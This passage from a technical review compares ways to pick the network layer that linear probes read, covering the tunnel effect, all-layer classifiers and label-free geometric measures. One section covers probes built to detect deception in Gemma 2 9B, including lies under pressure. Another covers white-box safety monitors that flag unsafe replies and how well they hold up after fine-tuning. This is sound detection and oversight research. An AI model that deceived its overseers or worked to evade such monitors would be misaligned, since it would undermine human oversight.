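| Encoder–decoders, such as T5 | 80 | 12.4 |
| Decoders, such as GPT-2 | 48 | 1.6 |
| State-space (one Mamba model) | 8 | 6.1 |

The small lead for decoders does not contradict Skean and colleagues, because Batra and colleagues tested decoders only on multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the best layer's lead averaged 1.2 points across all types of model, compared with about 5 points on classification and 11 on sentence similarity.

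All these leads include some luck, because Batra and colleagues identified the best layer by its evaluation score. Nor is the last layer a particularly bad guess. It was the best one in 23.5% of the encoder comparisons and among the best three in 38.9%. A layer picked at random from a twelve-layer network would be best about 8% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time. (Batra and colleagues also propose a way to choose the layer without labels.)

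### The tunnel effect

In image networks, the first evidence against relying on the last layer came from data that differ from the training set. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and probed every layer. In VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, a probe on layer 7 already reached 95% of the final accuracy. They called the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. In the tunnel, accuracy on the training classes stays high, but images of the same class move closer together, and the representations end up varying in only about as many directions as there are classes.

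This compression makes the late layers worse for other tasks. A network trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, can send all cats to nearly the same point without losing accuracy, but a linear probe would then struggle to tell a Siamese from a Persian. Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100 to networks trained on the ten different classes of CIFAR-10. In most of their experiments, the probes worked best on the last layer before the tunnel.

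When Masarczyk and colleagues made a plain feedforward network deeper, the extractor stayed the same length and only the tunnel grew. Training on more classes shortened the tunnel. The tunnel layers' weights changed little during training, but accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers reset them to their starting values.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, suspected that small images and few classes had exaggerated the effect. They trained 64 networks under different conditions and fitted 8,604 probes. For each network, they calculated the accuracy of the penultimate layer, the one just before the output, on new datasets as a percentage of the best layer's accuracy. For example, if the best layer scores 80% and the penultimate layer 60%, the result is 75%. Averaged over eight such datasets, the result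 was below 80% for 39 of the networks and at least 95% for only four.

Training conditions made a large difference to the surviving share. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised it from 64% to 78%, while using a 17-layer VGG instead of an 11-layer one lowered it from 89% to 69%. The number of training classes affected this measure most. Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one.

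They therefore revised the hypothesis: more varied training data make the tunnel start later, and sufficiently varied data remove it. They also found that accuracy on the training classes does not reliably show where the tunnel starts. In one 17-layer network, accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9, but accuracy on the training classes did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14. Someone using the original definition to choose a layer for new data would have picked one five layers too deep.

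### Harder datasets and damaged images

The vision models that Odonnat and colleagues tested in November had trained on far larger collections than CIFAR-10, but their last layers still did worse on some images. Odonnat and colleagues defined a dataset's difficulty as the average error of the last-layer probe across the 15 models. The harder the dataset, the more accuracy the best location added, with a rank correlation of 0.87. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both quantities put the 18 datasets in exactly the same order.)

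Part of this correlation is automatic. If the last layer is right 99% of the time, no other location can add more than one percentage point. The trend can reverse if we count the share of errors removed. In a supervised vision transformer (ViT) with 307 million parameters, using the best location removed 5.4 of the 10.1 points of error on flower photographs (53%), but 7.3 of the 54.9 points on sketches (13%). These gains come from choosing both the layer and the point within it, so they do not isolate the effect of depth.

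Another experiment by Odonnat and colleagues gives better evidence about depth. They trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption got worse, the best-performing layer was earlier in the network. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this, because it limits the size of a gain, not where the gain occurs. But the shift here is between the probe's training and test images, and a layer could withstand that better or worse than a shift away from the network's own training data.

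More training seems to reduce the problem, in line with what Harun and colleagues found. In the supervised ViT family, the best location removed 15.7% of the errors. In DINOv3, a self-supervised family that had processed the most training data, it removed 7.6%. Model size had no significant effect. The families also differ in architecture, training method and data quality, so Odonnat and colleagues do not treat the comparison as proof that more training caused the difference.

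### Why late layers get worse

Skean and colleagues attributed the strength of middle layers to autoregressive training, in which a model learns by predicting the next piece of its input. Their evidence came from probing five vision transformers on ImageNet. In four, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. It peaked in the middle only in AIM, the one model trained to predict the next image patch.

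In reply, Odonnat and colleagues pointed out in their March study that these networks had been trained on ImageNet, so the test could not show how they handle unfamiliar data. The researchers probed a non-autoregressive ViT on other datasets and found that accuracy fell in the late layers, especially on the datasets they judged furthest from the training data. When they fine-tuned the network on each dataset and probed it again, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. They concluded that distribution shift is the main cause of the decline.

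A model doesn't have to be autoregressive to have a weak last layer. BERT is not autoregressive, and its last layer was rarely the best one in the study of social bias described earlier. Autoregression also doesn't guarantee a large loss. AIMv2, a newer autoregressive vision family, gained 1.8 points from using the best location at the 307-million-parameter size, compared with 4.4 for the supervised ViT.

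The fine-tuning experiment, however, both makes the images familiar and trains the network to predict the same labels as the probe. The late layers might improve only because they now specialise in the probe's task, even if unfamiliar images had never been a problem. A cleaner test would continue the original kind of training on the new images, without the probe's labels, and then probe again.

For language models, the difference between the training task and the user's task explains the last layer's weakness more convincingly than unfamiliar data does. Many MTEB tasks use product reviews, tweets and forum questions, which resemble the web text that language models train on, yet an earlier layer still does better than the last. The last layer has to support a prediction of the next token, while the user wants a summary of the whole text. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer may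 specialise too much in its training objective. Sentence encoders fit this explanation well, because their training directly rewards a good vector for the whole text, and with the CLS readout their best layer is near the end.

The evidence therefore favours a broader explanation than autoregression or distribution shift alone. Late layers specialise in the training task and data, and they get worse for a user whose task or data differ. Odonnat and colleagues offer a similar intuition, that layers near the classification head tend to specialise.

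*TAPIOCA* (2026) describes one way unfamiliar inputs could cause problems. It fits a linear approximation to one layer of a language model, once on mathematics questions close to the model's familiar data and once on religion questions far from that data. The layer stretched the two sets of representations differently, even though its weights were the same. Some layers can amplify the directions in which unfamiliar inputs already stand out, and removing such layers improved the model's performance. The paper fits its approximation to an early layer, so this mechanism doesn't by itself explain why the decline comes late.

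### Where the layer hardly matters

The choice of layer often makes little difference across a wide range between the early layers and the last one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Sadeghi and Becker probed three language models at ten depths. They measured AUROC, the share of pairs of one positive and one negative example that a probe ranks correctly. A difference of 0.01 between two layers therefore means one more correctly ranked pair in every hundred.

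One task was to recognise true answers to questions. Another used PopQA, a set of factual questions. There the probe had to predict, before the model answered, whether any of six attempts would be correct. These are the AUROCs at seven of the ten depths:

| Depth | True answers, Llama 3.1 8B | True answers, Qwen3.5 9B | True answers, Gemma 3 12B | PopQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
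| 1/8 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.650 |
| 1/4 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.918 | 0.885 |
| 3/8 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| 1/2 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| 5/8 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
| 3/4 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.917 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| 7/8 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.915 |

On PopQA, every layer at a relative depth of 0.375 or more scored within 0.01 of the maximum in Llama and Qwen, and within 0.03 in Gemma. Across all three tasks, including review sentiment, scores for these layers varied by at most 0.04. Sadeghi and Becker had chosen their layer in advance, at a depth of about 0.44. When they selected each layer's best probe on one part of the held-out data and scored it on another, the best layer beat their fixed choice by no more than 0.006.

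The last layer could still be weak, because Sadeghi and Becker stopped at seven eighths of the depth. Small differences can also matter more when scores are close to 1. For true answers in Llama, the AUROC falls from a peak of 0.960 to 0.937 at the deepest layer they tested, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises by more than half, from 4.0% to 6.3%. That might matter to someone who must keep false alarms very rare, but it would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the model represents truthfulness.

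Which tokens were scored mattered more here than which layer was used. Sadeghi and Becker normally scored the last token. Taking the highest score over all tokens instead lowered the AUROC for true answers by 0.05 to 0.10, but they had fitted their probe only to last tokens, which put the maximum at a disadvantage. By contrast, Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the maximum did much better than the last token for their harm probes.

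For a property like truthfulness, a layer in the middle of the network is usually a safe choice, and a long search for a better one will gain little. The choice matters much more when the alternative is a layer in the first quarter of the network or the last layer of a model trained for a different task. It is also worth checking when the new data look unlike anything in training.

Decisions about the probe's training data can affect its performance much more than the choice of layer. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model the same factual statement after two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception, and trained a probe to tell which prompt the model had received. They varied the wording of the prompts, the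 statements, the tokens and the layer. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%.

The figure for the layer covers only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42. These lie between roughly half and three quarters of the depth, where Sadeghi and Becker also found little variation. Including a very early layer would probably have raised the layer's share. The comparison is also uneven because changing the pair of prompts changes what the probe learns to detect, while changing the layer changes only which activations it uses.

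Still, the choice of training prompts made a large difference at a single layer. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe trained at layer 20 with the usual prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Training with prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So on most datasets a linear probe could separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly, and the weaker scores came from training examples that didn't match the test.

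## Whether all layers together tell more than the best one

A classifier that reads every layer removes the need to choose one. But it has far more numbers to read and usually more weights to fit, so it is worth using only if it beats a probe on a well-chosen layer. Few published comparisons test exactly that. Most compare it with a probe on the last layer, which is often a poor choice, or give the all-layer classifier some other advantage, such as more tokens to read.

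### What the other layers can add

A trained network is deterministic, so anyone who has its weights and every token's vector at layer 5 can compute all the later layers. Recording those layers therefore adds no information to a complete record of layer 5. De la Jara and colleagues accept this as a limit on their own method. Recording the path through the layers can still preserve evidence that later layers discard.

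Researchers rarely keep the complete state of every layer, though. They usually keep only the last layer, or one vector per layer, such as the average over tokens. The average at layer 6 depends on the individual token vectors at layer 5, not just their average, so it can contain information that the average at layer 5 lacks. The same is true of the vector for a single token, such as BERT's CLS token. A series of pooled vectors can therefore contain more information than any one of them, even though a series of complete states can't contain more than the first.

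De la Jara and colleagues use a standard identity to show where evidence beyond the last layer would have to be. Let E be an image's last representation and R its path up to that point. Let P be the distribution of R and E for familiar images, meaning images like those in the training data, and Q the distribution for unfamiliar ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over cases drawn from P, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The chain rule for this divergence gives

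D(P(R, E) ‖ Q(R, E)) = D(P(E) ‖ Q(E)) + mean over e of D(P(R | E = e) ‖ Q(R | E = e))

The first term on the right is the difference visible at the last layer. The second is the difference that remains in the path when we compare images with the same last representation. It is never negative, and it is zero when familiar and unfamiliar images with the same last representation have the same distribution of paths. Invertible layers guarantee this, but only if E is the complete last state, which then determines the whole path. If E is an average over tokens, images with different paths can still have the same E.

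Suppose an early layer holds two bits, a and b, and the last layer keeps only b. In both familiar and unfamiliar images, b is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two bits agree in 90% of familiar images but in only 50% of unfamiliar ones. The last layer then contains no evidence of which kind an image is, and the remainder is 0.53 bits. If both kinds are equally common, a detector that labels an image unfamiliar whenever the bits disagree is right 70% of the time. But this detector works just as well with the early layer alone as with all the layers. A positive remainder is a reason to look beyond the last layer, but it doesn't show that several layers are better than the best one.

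In a language model, all the layers together may well contain no more information than the best one. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the last layer almost surely identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the activations at every layer. If reading more layers helps, it must be because the information becomes easier to use.

A classifier that uses all layers can outperform one that uses only the best layer, even in a tiny network. Let the input be (x₁, x₂, x₃), where each number is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let one layer replace x₃ with the product x₁x₂. The label is "yes" when x₃ is +1 and x₁ equals x₂, which is true in two of the eight cases. A linear classifier can get at most seven cases right from the input, because it can't compute the product. It can get at most six right from the layer's output, because the layer discards x₃. With both, it can add x₃ to x₁x₂, predict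 "yes" when the sum is above 1, and get all eight right. A nonlinear classifier could do equally well from the input alone, so the advantage of using all layers should shrink as the classifier becomes more flexible.

A linear classifier cannot get any information from displacements that it could not get from the states. Each displacement is the difference between two states, so any weights on the displacements are equivalent to some weights on the states. If the classifier does better with displacements, they must either leave out something misleading or present the information in a form that helps training find a better solution.

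### A classifier that reads the whole path

Damirchi and colleagues trained a classifier on sequences of displacement vectors, with one sequence for each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question. As in their tests of lengths and angles, each sequence runs through all the layers of the first token, then all the layers of the second, and so on. A 50-token question and answer in a 32-layer model gives 1,600 vectors. The classifier, an LSTM, processes the sequence step by step while updating a running memory, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Their baseline is a linear probe on the last token at the middle layer.

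They trained both on one dataset and tested them on others. For Llama-3.1-8B, with ARC-Challenge as the training set, the LSTM averaged 79.3% on eight other datasets and the probe 70.5%. The LSTM had the higher average for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 points. For Qwen2.5-14B, its lead was 9 to 17 points for three training sets. On new questions from the training dataset, however, the Llama probe beat the LSTM in three of eight cases. The LSTM's advantage is therefore mainly in transfer to other datasets. This fits with *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, which found that one middle layer did better within ARC-Challenge.

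More than half of the LSTM's 8.8-point lead over the probe after training on ARC-Challenge comes from one test set, BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage. The LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ and the probe 55.5%. On the other seven test sets, the LSTM averaged 76.8% and the probe 72.6%. The LSTM's BoolQ score is also strange, because the same kind of LSTM reached only 85.1% when it trained on BoolQ itself.

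The probe's fixed layer explains little of the difference. Damirchi and colleagues also fitted probes at each of the 16 layers from the middle of Llama to the end. Taking the best of these instead of the middle one raises the average accuracy by 0.9 points for ARC-Challenge, 1.4 for ARC-Easy and 2.1 for OpenBookQA, even when the test scores decide which layer is best. The LSTM is still ahead by about 8, 4 and 9 points. (These averages include the training dataset.)

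But the LSTM also has far more weights, about 4.8 million compared with about 4,100 in a linear probe on Llama, and it reads every token while the probe reads one. Damirchi and colleagues ran several reduced versions that help separate the effects of these advantages from that of depth. The table gives the average accuracy on datasets not used in training.

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge (%) | Trained on ARC-Easy (%) | Trained on OpenBookQA (%) |
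| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe: last token, middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM: all tokens, middle layer | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| LSTM: last token, all layers | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| LSTM: all tokens, all layers | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Same displacements, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| LSTM: all tokens, all layers, states instead of displacements | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

An LSTM on one layer transfers no better than the linear probe, so its size and the extra tokens don't help by themselves. However, this LSTM appears to read only what the middle layer adds, while the probe reads the accumulated state. An LSTM on the middle layer's states would be a fairer control. When both classifiers read only the last token, the LSTM on all layers beats the probe on one layer by 3.2 points after training on ARC-Challenge and 5.1 after training on ARC-Easy. This comparison comes closest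 in the table to isolating the effect of depth, although the type of classifier still differs. Including the other tokens adds 5.6 points for ARC-Challenge but only 0.3 for ARC-Easy.

The results with states do not fit well with the argument that displacements remove misleading wording. States transferred better than displacements after training on ARC-Challenge, about equally well after ARC-Easy, and much worse after OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the OpenBookQA result to that dataset's prompts, which contain a relevant fact before the question. The two versions' averages over the three training sets differ by less than a point.

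They found a similar pattern for toxic text. They trained on one dataset and tested on ToxiGen, where hate speech is often implicit and keywords help little. Displacements did better than states in three of four models, by at most 2.2 points, and both beat the linear probe in all four. The evidence is fairly good that the LSTM gains from reading many layers and tokens, but weak that it should read the changes between layers rather than the states themselves.

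### Whether the order of the layers matters

The classifier that ignores order passes every displacement through the same small network, averages the outputs and classifies the average. It scored 3.6 to 6.1 points lower than the LSTM on transfer. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that both the updates and their order are informative.

De la Jara and colleagues reached a different conclusion about images. They found that each image's path is continuous, meaning that its state at one layer helps predict its state at the next. A linear prediction explained 30% to 77% of the variance when both states came from the same image, and none when they came from different images. But the path has no privileged direction. Their results stayed consistent when they rearranged the layers in one fixed way for all images, and predicting backwards was easier than predicting forwards with every type of network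 they tried.

Easier backward prediction does not mean that the network computes backwards. In an example from De la Jara and colleagues, X is normally distributed with variance 1, the state at one layer is (X, 0), and the next layer computes (X, M(X² − 1)). A linear predictor can recover the earlier state perfectly from the later one, because the later state contains X. It can't produce the squared term when predicting forwards, so it explains only 1/(1 + 2M²) of the later state's variance, or a third if M is 1.

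The two findings about order are compatible because the researchers removed different things. Under a fixed rearrangement, a classifier can learn that the third vector it reads always comes from layer 9, so it loses no information. Averaging also removes the information about which layer each update came from, so an update counts the same at layer 3 as at layer 30. A classifier may need to know the layer of each update but be able to read the layers in any order. To test this, researchers could train the LSTM on layers in a fixed shuffled order, or attach a layer number to each update before averaging.

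De la Jara and colleagues also tested four kinds of sequence model, including an LSTM, that use the whole path so far to detect unfamiliar images. They found no consistent improvement over a small network that uses only the current state. This is not surprising, since each state already summarises much of the earlier computation.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The surprise score of De la Jara and colleagues starts with the average state of each class at every layer, which gives a typical path for the class. They assign a new image to the class whose average last state is nearest and subtract that class's path from the image's own. This leaves a deviation r(l) at each layer. A small network that has trained only on familiar images predicts each deviation from the one before. If r̂(l) is the prediction and σ² its usual squared error, then

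surprise = Σ (r(l+1) − r̂(l+1))² / σ²

summed over all layers and coordinates. They combine this with an existing detector by putting both scores on a common scale, removing the part of the surprise that a linear regression on the detector's score can predict, and adding 0.3 times the rest. They fixed the 0.3 in advance.

They tested the combination with four existing detectors on 38 vision networks and four benchmarks, which gives 152 comparisons per detector. They measured the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Three of the detectors use only the final representation, while the fourth, X-Mahalanobis, already pools several layers.

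| Existing detector | Layers it uses | Average reduction in false positive rate (points) | Comparisons improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis++ | Last | 4.3 | 131 of 152 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Last | 8.7 | 142 of 152 |
| Nearest neighbours | Last | 8.8 | 127 of 152 |
| X-Mahalanobis | Several | 2.7 | 106 of 152 |

The smaller gain over X-Mahalanobis suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from using more than one layer. On the unfamiliar images that most resemble familiar ones, the average gain over X-Mahalanobis was only 0.6 points, and the surprise score helped in 74 of the 152 comparisons.

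Adding any good second score to a detector may improve it, whether or not the score comes from the path. De la Jara and colleagues tested this in 24 comparisons that started from Mahalanobis++. Adding the surprise score, which comes from the whole path, lowered the false positive rate by 3.4 points. Adding Relative Mahalanobis, which comes from the last layer, lowered it by 3.1, and adding random noise raised it by 0.8. Adding the surprise score after Relative Mahalanobis still lowered the rate by another 2.7 points, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

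In the example with two bits, one early layer was as good as the whole path, so the most informative comparison would be with a detector that uses only the best intermediate layer. Choosing that layer fairly would be hard, because someone who builds such a detector usually has no unfamiliar images to validate it on. This difficulty is a practical reason to use all layers, even if one would have been enough.

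### Gains over the last layer

De la Jara and colleagues also used the updates to classify images. They fit a linear probe to each layer's update, combined the probes' predictions with weights chosen on validation images, and mixed the result with the prediction of a probe on the last layer. Across six networks and 12 datasets, this beat the last-layer probe alone in 71 of 72 cases, by 4.4 points on average, and lost by 0.07 points in the other.

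Much of that gain probably reflects a weak last layer. On a dataset of car models, where the average gain was largest, three networks whose probe accuracy peaked around the last quarter of their depth gained 12 to 16 points, while CLIP, whose accuracy rose sharply at its final representation, gained 1.4. A probe on one better layer might have recovered much of the difference. Odonnat and colleagues gained as much on other datasets just by moving the probe to the best location in a supervised vision transformer. Whether probes used the states or the updates also mattered less than access to the layers. Using updates instead of states added 0.6 to 1.4 points in four of the six networks and made almost no difference in the other two.

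Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, use an attention mechanism to combine the layers of vision transformers. They take two vectors from every layer, the CLS token and the average over image patches, so a 12-layer network provides 24 vectors. The attention mechanism weights these vectors, and a linear classifier takes the weighted combination as input. Unlike the layer weights in ELMo, which are fixed for a task, these weights can change from image to image.

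They tested nine networks on 20 datasets and compared several classifiers with a linear probe on the last layer's CLS vector. These are the average gains over that probe:

| Vectors available | Type of classifier | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer, CLS and patch average | Linear | 1.3 |
| Last layer, CLS and patch average | Attention | 1.8 |
| Last layer, all tokens | Attention | 5.3 |
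| All layers, CLS and patch average | Linear | 3.8 |
| All layers, CLS and patch average | Attention | 5.5 |

With the same two vectors per layer and the same type of classifier, using all layers instead of only the last adds 2.5 points for the linear classifier and 3.7 for the attention classifier. But reading every token of the last layer is almost as good on average as reading all the layers in pooled form. We would expect this from the determinism argument. The other layers make up for much of what pooling discards, so they add less when the classifier can read the tokens directly.

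The averages hide differences between datasets. Reading all the tokens of the last layer worked better for traffic signs, house numbers, cars and aircraft, where small details in specific places matter. Reading all layers in pooled form worked better for facial expressions and for most satellite and medical images. On four datasets, Ciernik and colleagues also gave a classifier all the tokens from four layers, and it did better than either approach. So some information was hard to read from the last layer alone, even with all its tokens.

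One experiment compared the fusion of all layers with the best single layer on the same four datasets. For each single layer, an attention classifier used all the tokens. The pooled fusion often beat the best single layer, although it used far fewer vectors. The exceptions were traffic signs, where single-layer accuracy peaked early in the network, and masked autoencoders, which have no training signal for their CLS token and keep most of their information in the patches. This is the most direct evidence that several layers can beat the best one, but it covers only a few datasets.

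Overfitting hurt both ways of combining layers, as expected from the number of coordinates, since a linear classifier on all layers of a medium-sized network takes 18,432 as input. On a dataset with fewer than 3,000 training images of pets, the all-layer linear classifier scored 2.0 points below the last-layer probe, while the attention classifier scored 0.3 points above it. On 262,144 images of tissue samples, the linear classifier did better, gaining 5.3 points to the attention classifier's 2.9. For two classes and a medium-sized network, the linear classifier has about 37,000 weights and the attention classifier has 4.7 million. Ciernik and colleagues found that the attention classifier fitted the tissue training data much better than the test data.

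### Gains over a good layer

The result is different when all layers are compared with a good layer near the end instead of the last one. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, compared a linear probe at 80% depth with a linear probe on all layers joined together. Six language models wrote replies to 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and another model labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. The probes predicted these labels from the hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

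| Classifier | BeaverTails, 80% depth (AUROC, %) | BeaverTails, all layers | Toxic-chat, 80% depth | Toxic-chat, all layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 96.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Nonlinear, 64 hidden units | 92.5 | 84.7 | 83.5 | 72.9 |

The two linear probes performed almost equally well. The nonlinear classifier lost 8 to 11 points when given all layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, joining the layers increases the number of coordinates from 4,096 to 131,072, and the training set had only 600 examples. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger input may need different regularisation (a different penalty on large weights), but did not test this.

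They did vary the penalty for linear probes on trivia questions, where the probe had to identify the correct option before the model answered. With the standard penalty, the all-layer probe averaged 93.2% over six versions of the task, and the single-layer probe averaged 93.4%. With a penalty a hundred times as strong, the all-layer probe averaged 93.7%. They reported the single-layer probe's results at only one penalty, so a stronger penalty might have improved those too. Differences this small depend on how carefully researchers tune each probe.

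Their study also shows how easily a gain from another change can be credited to using all layers. Instead of raw coordinates, they can describe each example by the angles between its hidden state and those of a few hundred fixed reference examples, which they call anchors. They tested this on predicting whether a partly written solution to a mathematics problem would turn out to be correct. An ordinary probe at 80% depth scored 77.9%. Using anchors raised the score to 81.6% at that same depth and to 81.8% with all layers, so nearly all of the gain came from the anchors.

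Reading several layers did help when the model changed after the probe's training. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to recognize unsafe prompts, then fine-tuned the models on examples of refusals while leaving the probes alone. These are the ranges of AUROC points lost over four kinds of fine-tuning:

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, ordinary coordinates | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
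| One layer, anchors | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Six layers joined, anchors | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |

When both measures used anchors, six layers held up better than one, especially in the larger model. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning shifts some layers more than others, and a large shift in any one layer affects a six-layer measure less. But the single-layer figures are averages over the same six layers, so a well-chosen layer might have held up better than the figures in the table. Bakker and Louizos also did not rescale the layers before joining them into one vector, so the layers with the longest vectors influence the angles most.

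### What a fair comparison must hold equal

To measure how much the extra layers help, researchers would have to give the single-layer and all-layer classifiers the same tokens. In the experiments on vision transformers, reading all the tokens of one layer helped about as much as reading all the layers, so researchers who make both changes at once can't tell which one helped.

Both classifiers should also be of the same type, and researchers should tune the penalty separately for each, because the same penalty does not suit 4,096 and 131,072 coordinates equally well. Giving both classifiers the same number of weights would not make the comparison fair either, because the one on all layers would then have to be simpler or compress its input. Researchers would do better to try several sizes for each classifier and use validation data to choose among them.

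Researchers should use the same validation data to choose the single layer. That baseline is too weak if they use the last layer by default, and too strong if they pick the layer with the highest test score. Another control is to combine several probes on one layer, since averaging predictions can reduce errors without any new information. De la Jara and colleagues ran a version of this control on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Their method gained 3.2 points over the last-layer probe. Combining predictions explained very little of that gain, since 3.0 points remained after they subtracted the gain from combining two last-layer probes with different random starting points.

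The linear comparison by Bakker and Louizos comes closest so far to meeting these conditions, and it found no advantage for all layers. But they trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, while the LSTM's advantage appeared mainly on datasets it wasn't trained on. Researchers might settle the disagreement with fairly little compute by repeating the transfer tests of Damirchi and colleagues with two linear probes on the last token, one reading all layers and the other reading the layer that did best on validation data.

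## Whether geometry can find the useful layer without labels

So far, finding the best layer has required labels, because the method is to fit a probe at every layer and compare the scores. Anyone who plans to fit a probe already has labels, so trying every layer only takes more computing time. In Batra and colleagues' survey, training probes took about 50 GPU-hours, compared with 2 for computing geometric measures. The lack of labels is a bigger problem for people who must store one vector per document before anyone knows what to look for. They need a rule that picks a good layer from the representations alone.

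### Counting the directions a layer uses

Many such rules measure how many directions the representations spread over. Run n texts through a network and stack their vectors at one layer as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank, also known as RankMe, is

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j

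If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. Singular values of 9 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.38, because nearly all the spread is along one direction.

A linear classifier can separate classes more easily when the points spread over more directions that help distinguish them. But effective rank also counts directions that don't, as Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. In the XOR example, the four inputs (x₁, x₂, 0) have an effective rank of 2. Replacing the 0 with the product x₁x₂ raises the rank to 3 and the probe's accuracy from chance to 100%. Replacing it with a constant 1 also raises the rank to 3, but the probe stays at chance. Subtracting each coordinate's average would fix this case, but not one where the third coordinate is random noise.

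Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its neighbours. Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle locates each of them. A common estimator uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are about equally dense in each small region, then in d dimensions

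P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In ten dimensions, one point in 1,024 does. The dimension d can therefore be estimated from n points as n / Σ log(r₂/r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are a point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and the sum is over all n points.

### Peak or valley

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for choosing a layer by its intrinsic dimension. The paper studies ESM-2, a family of protein sequence models, and Image GPT, which generates images piece by piece. In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. After close evolutionary relatives were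 excluded, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours on the low plateau were distant relatives, compared with 40% at the last layer.

In the two larger Image GPT models, the intrinsic dimension dipped at about 40% of the depth, where neighbouring images were also most likely to belong to the same class. Valeriani and colleagues therefore recommend the layers where intrinsic dimension reaches a minimum after its first peak.

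*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the opposite in five language models. Probes for syntax and meaning reached nearly full accuracy during the peak, not in the valley after it. The peak was absent in untrained models and mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of the text, so it reflects something the models had learned.

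Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. They used the last token and trained probes, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and compared nearest neighbours. Valeriani and colleagues also briefly tested the language model Llama 2 70B and found that sentiment was clearest at the first dip. But that model's profile had three peaks and two dips, so a user could not tell from its shape alone which dip to choose.

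The two findings conflict less than they seem to as guides for choosing a layer, because the probes of Cheng and colleagues stayed about equally accurate after the peak. The valley would then also be a good choice, as would most other late layers. Accuracy levels off roughly at the peak, so finding the peak helps someone who wants to stop the computation early. Someone who just wants a good layer could probably do as well by picking one about two thirds of the way through the network.

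### Entropy, curvature and invariance

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues proposed several other measures. Their entropy resembles the logarithm of effective rank but uses the squares of the singular values. They compute it either over the tokens of one prompt or over the average vectors of many prompts. (They also state a theorem that the effective rank is at most the exponential of this entropy. The inequality actually runs the other way. For singular values of 9 and 1, the effective rank is 1.38 and the exponential of the entropy is 1.07.)

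Their curvature has the same formula as the turning angle over depth, but it measures the path from token to token within one layer instead of the path from layer to layer. If z(k) is the vector of token k at that layer and v(k) = z(k+1) − z(k), the curvature is the average angle between v(k) and v(k+1). This gives one value per layer, so a plot of the values over depth is a layer profile.

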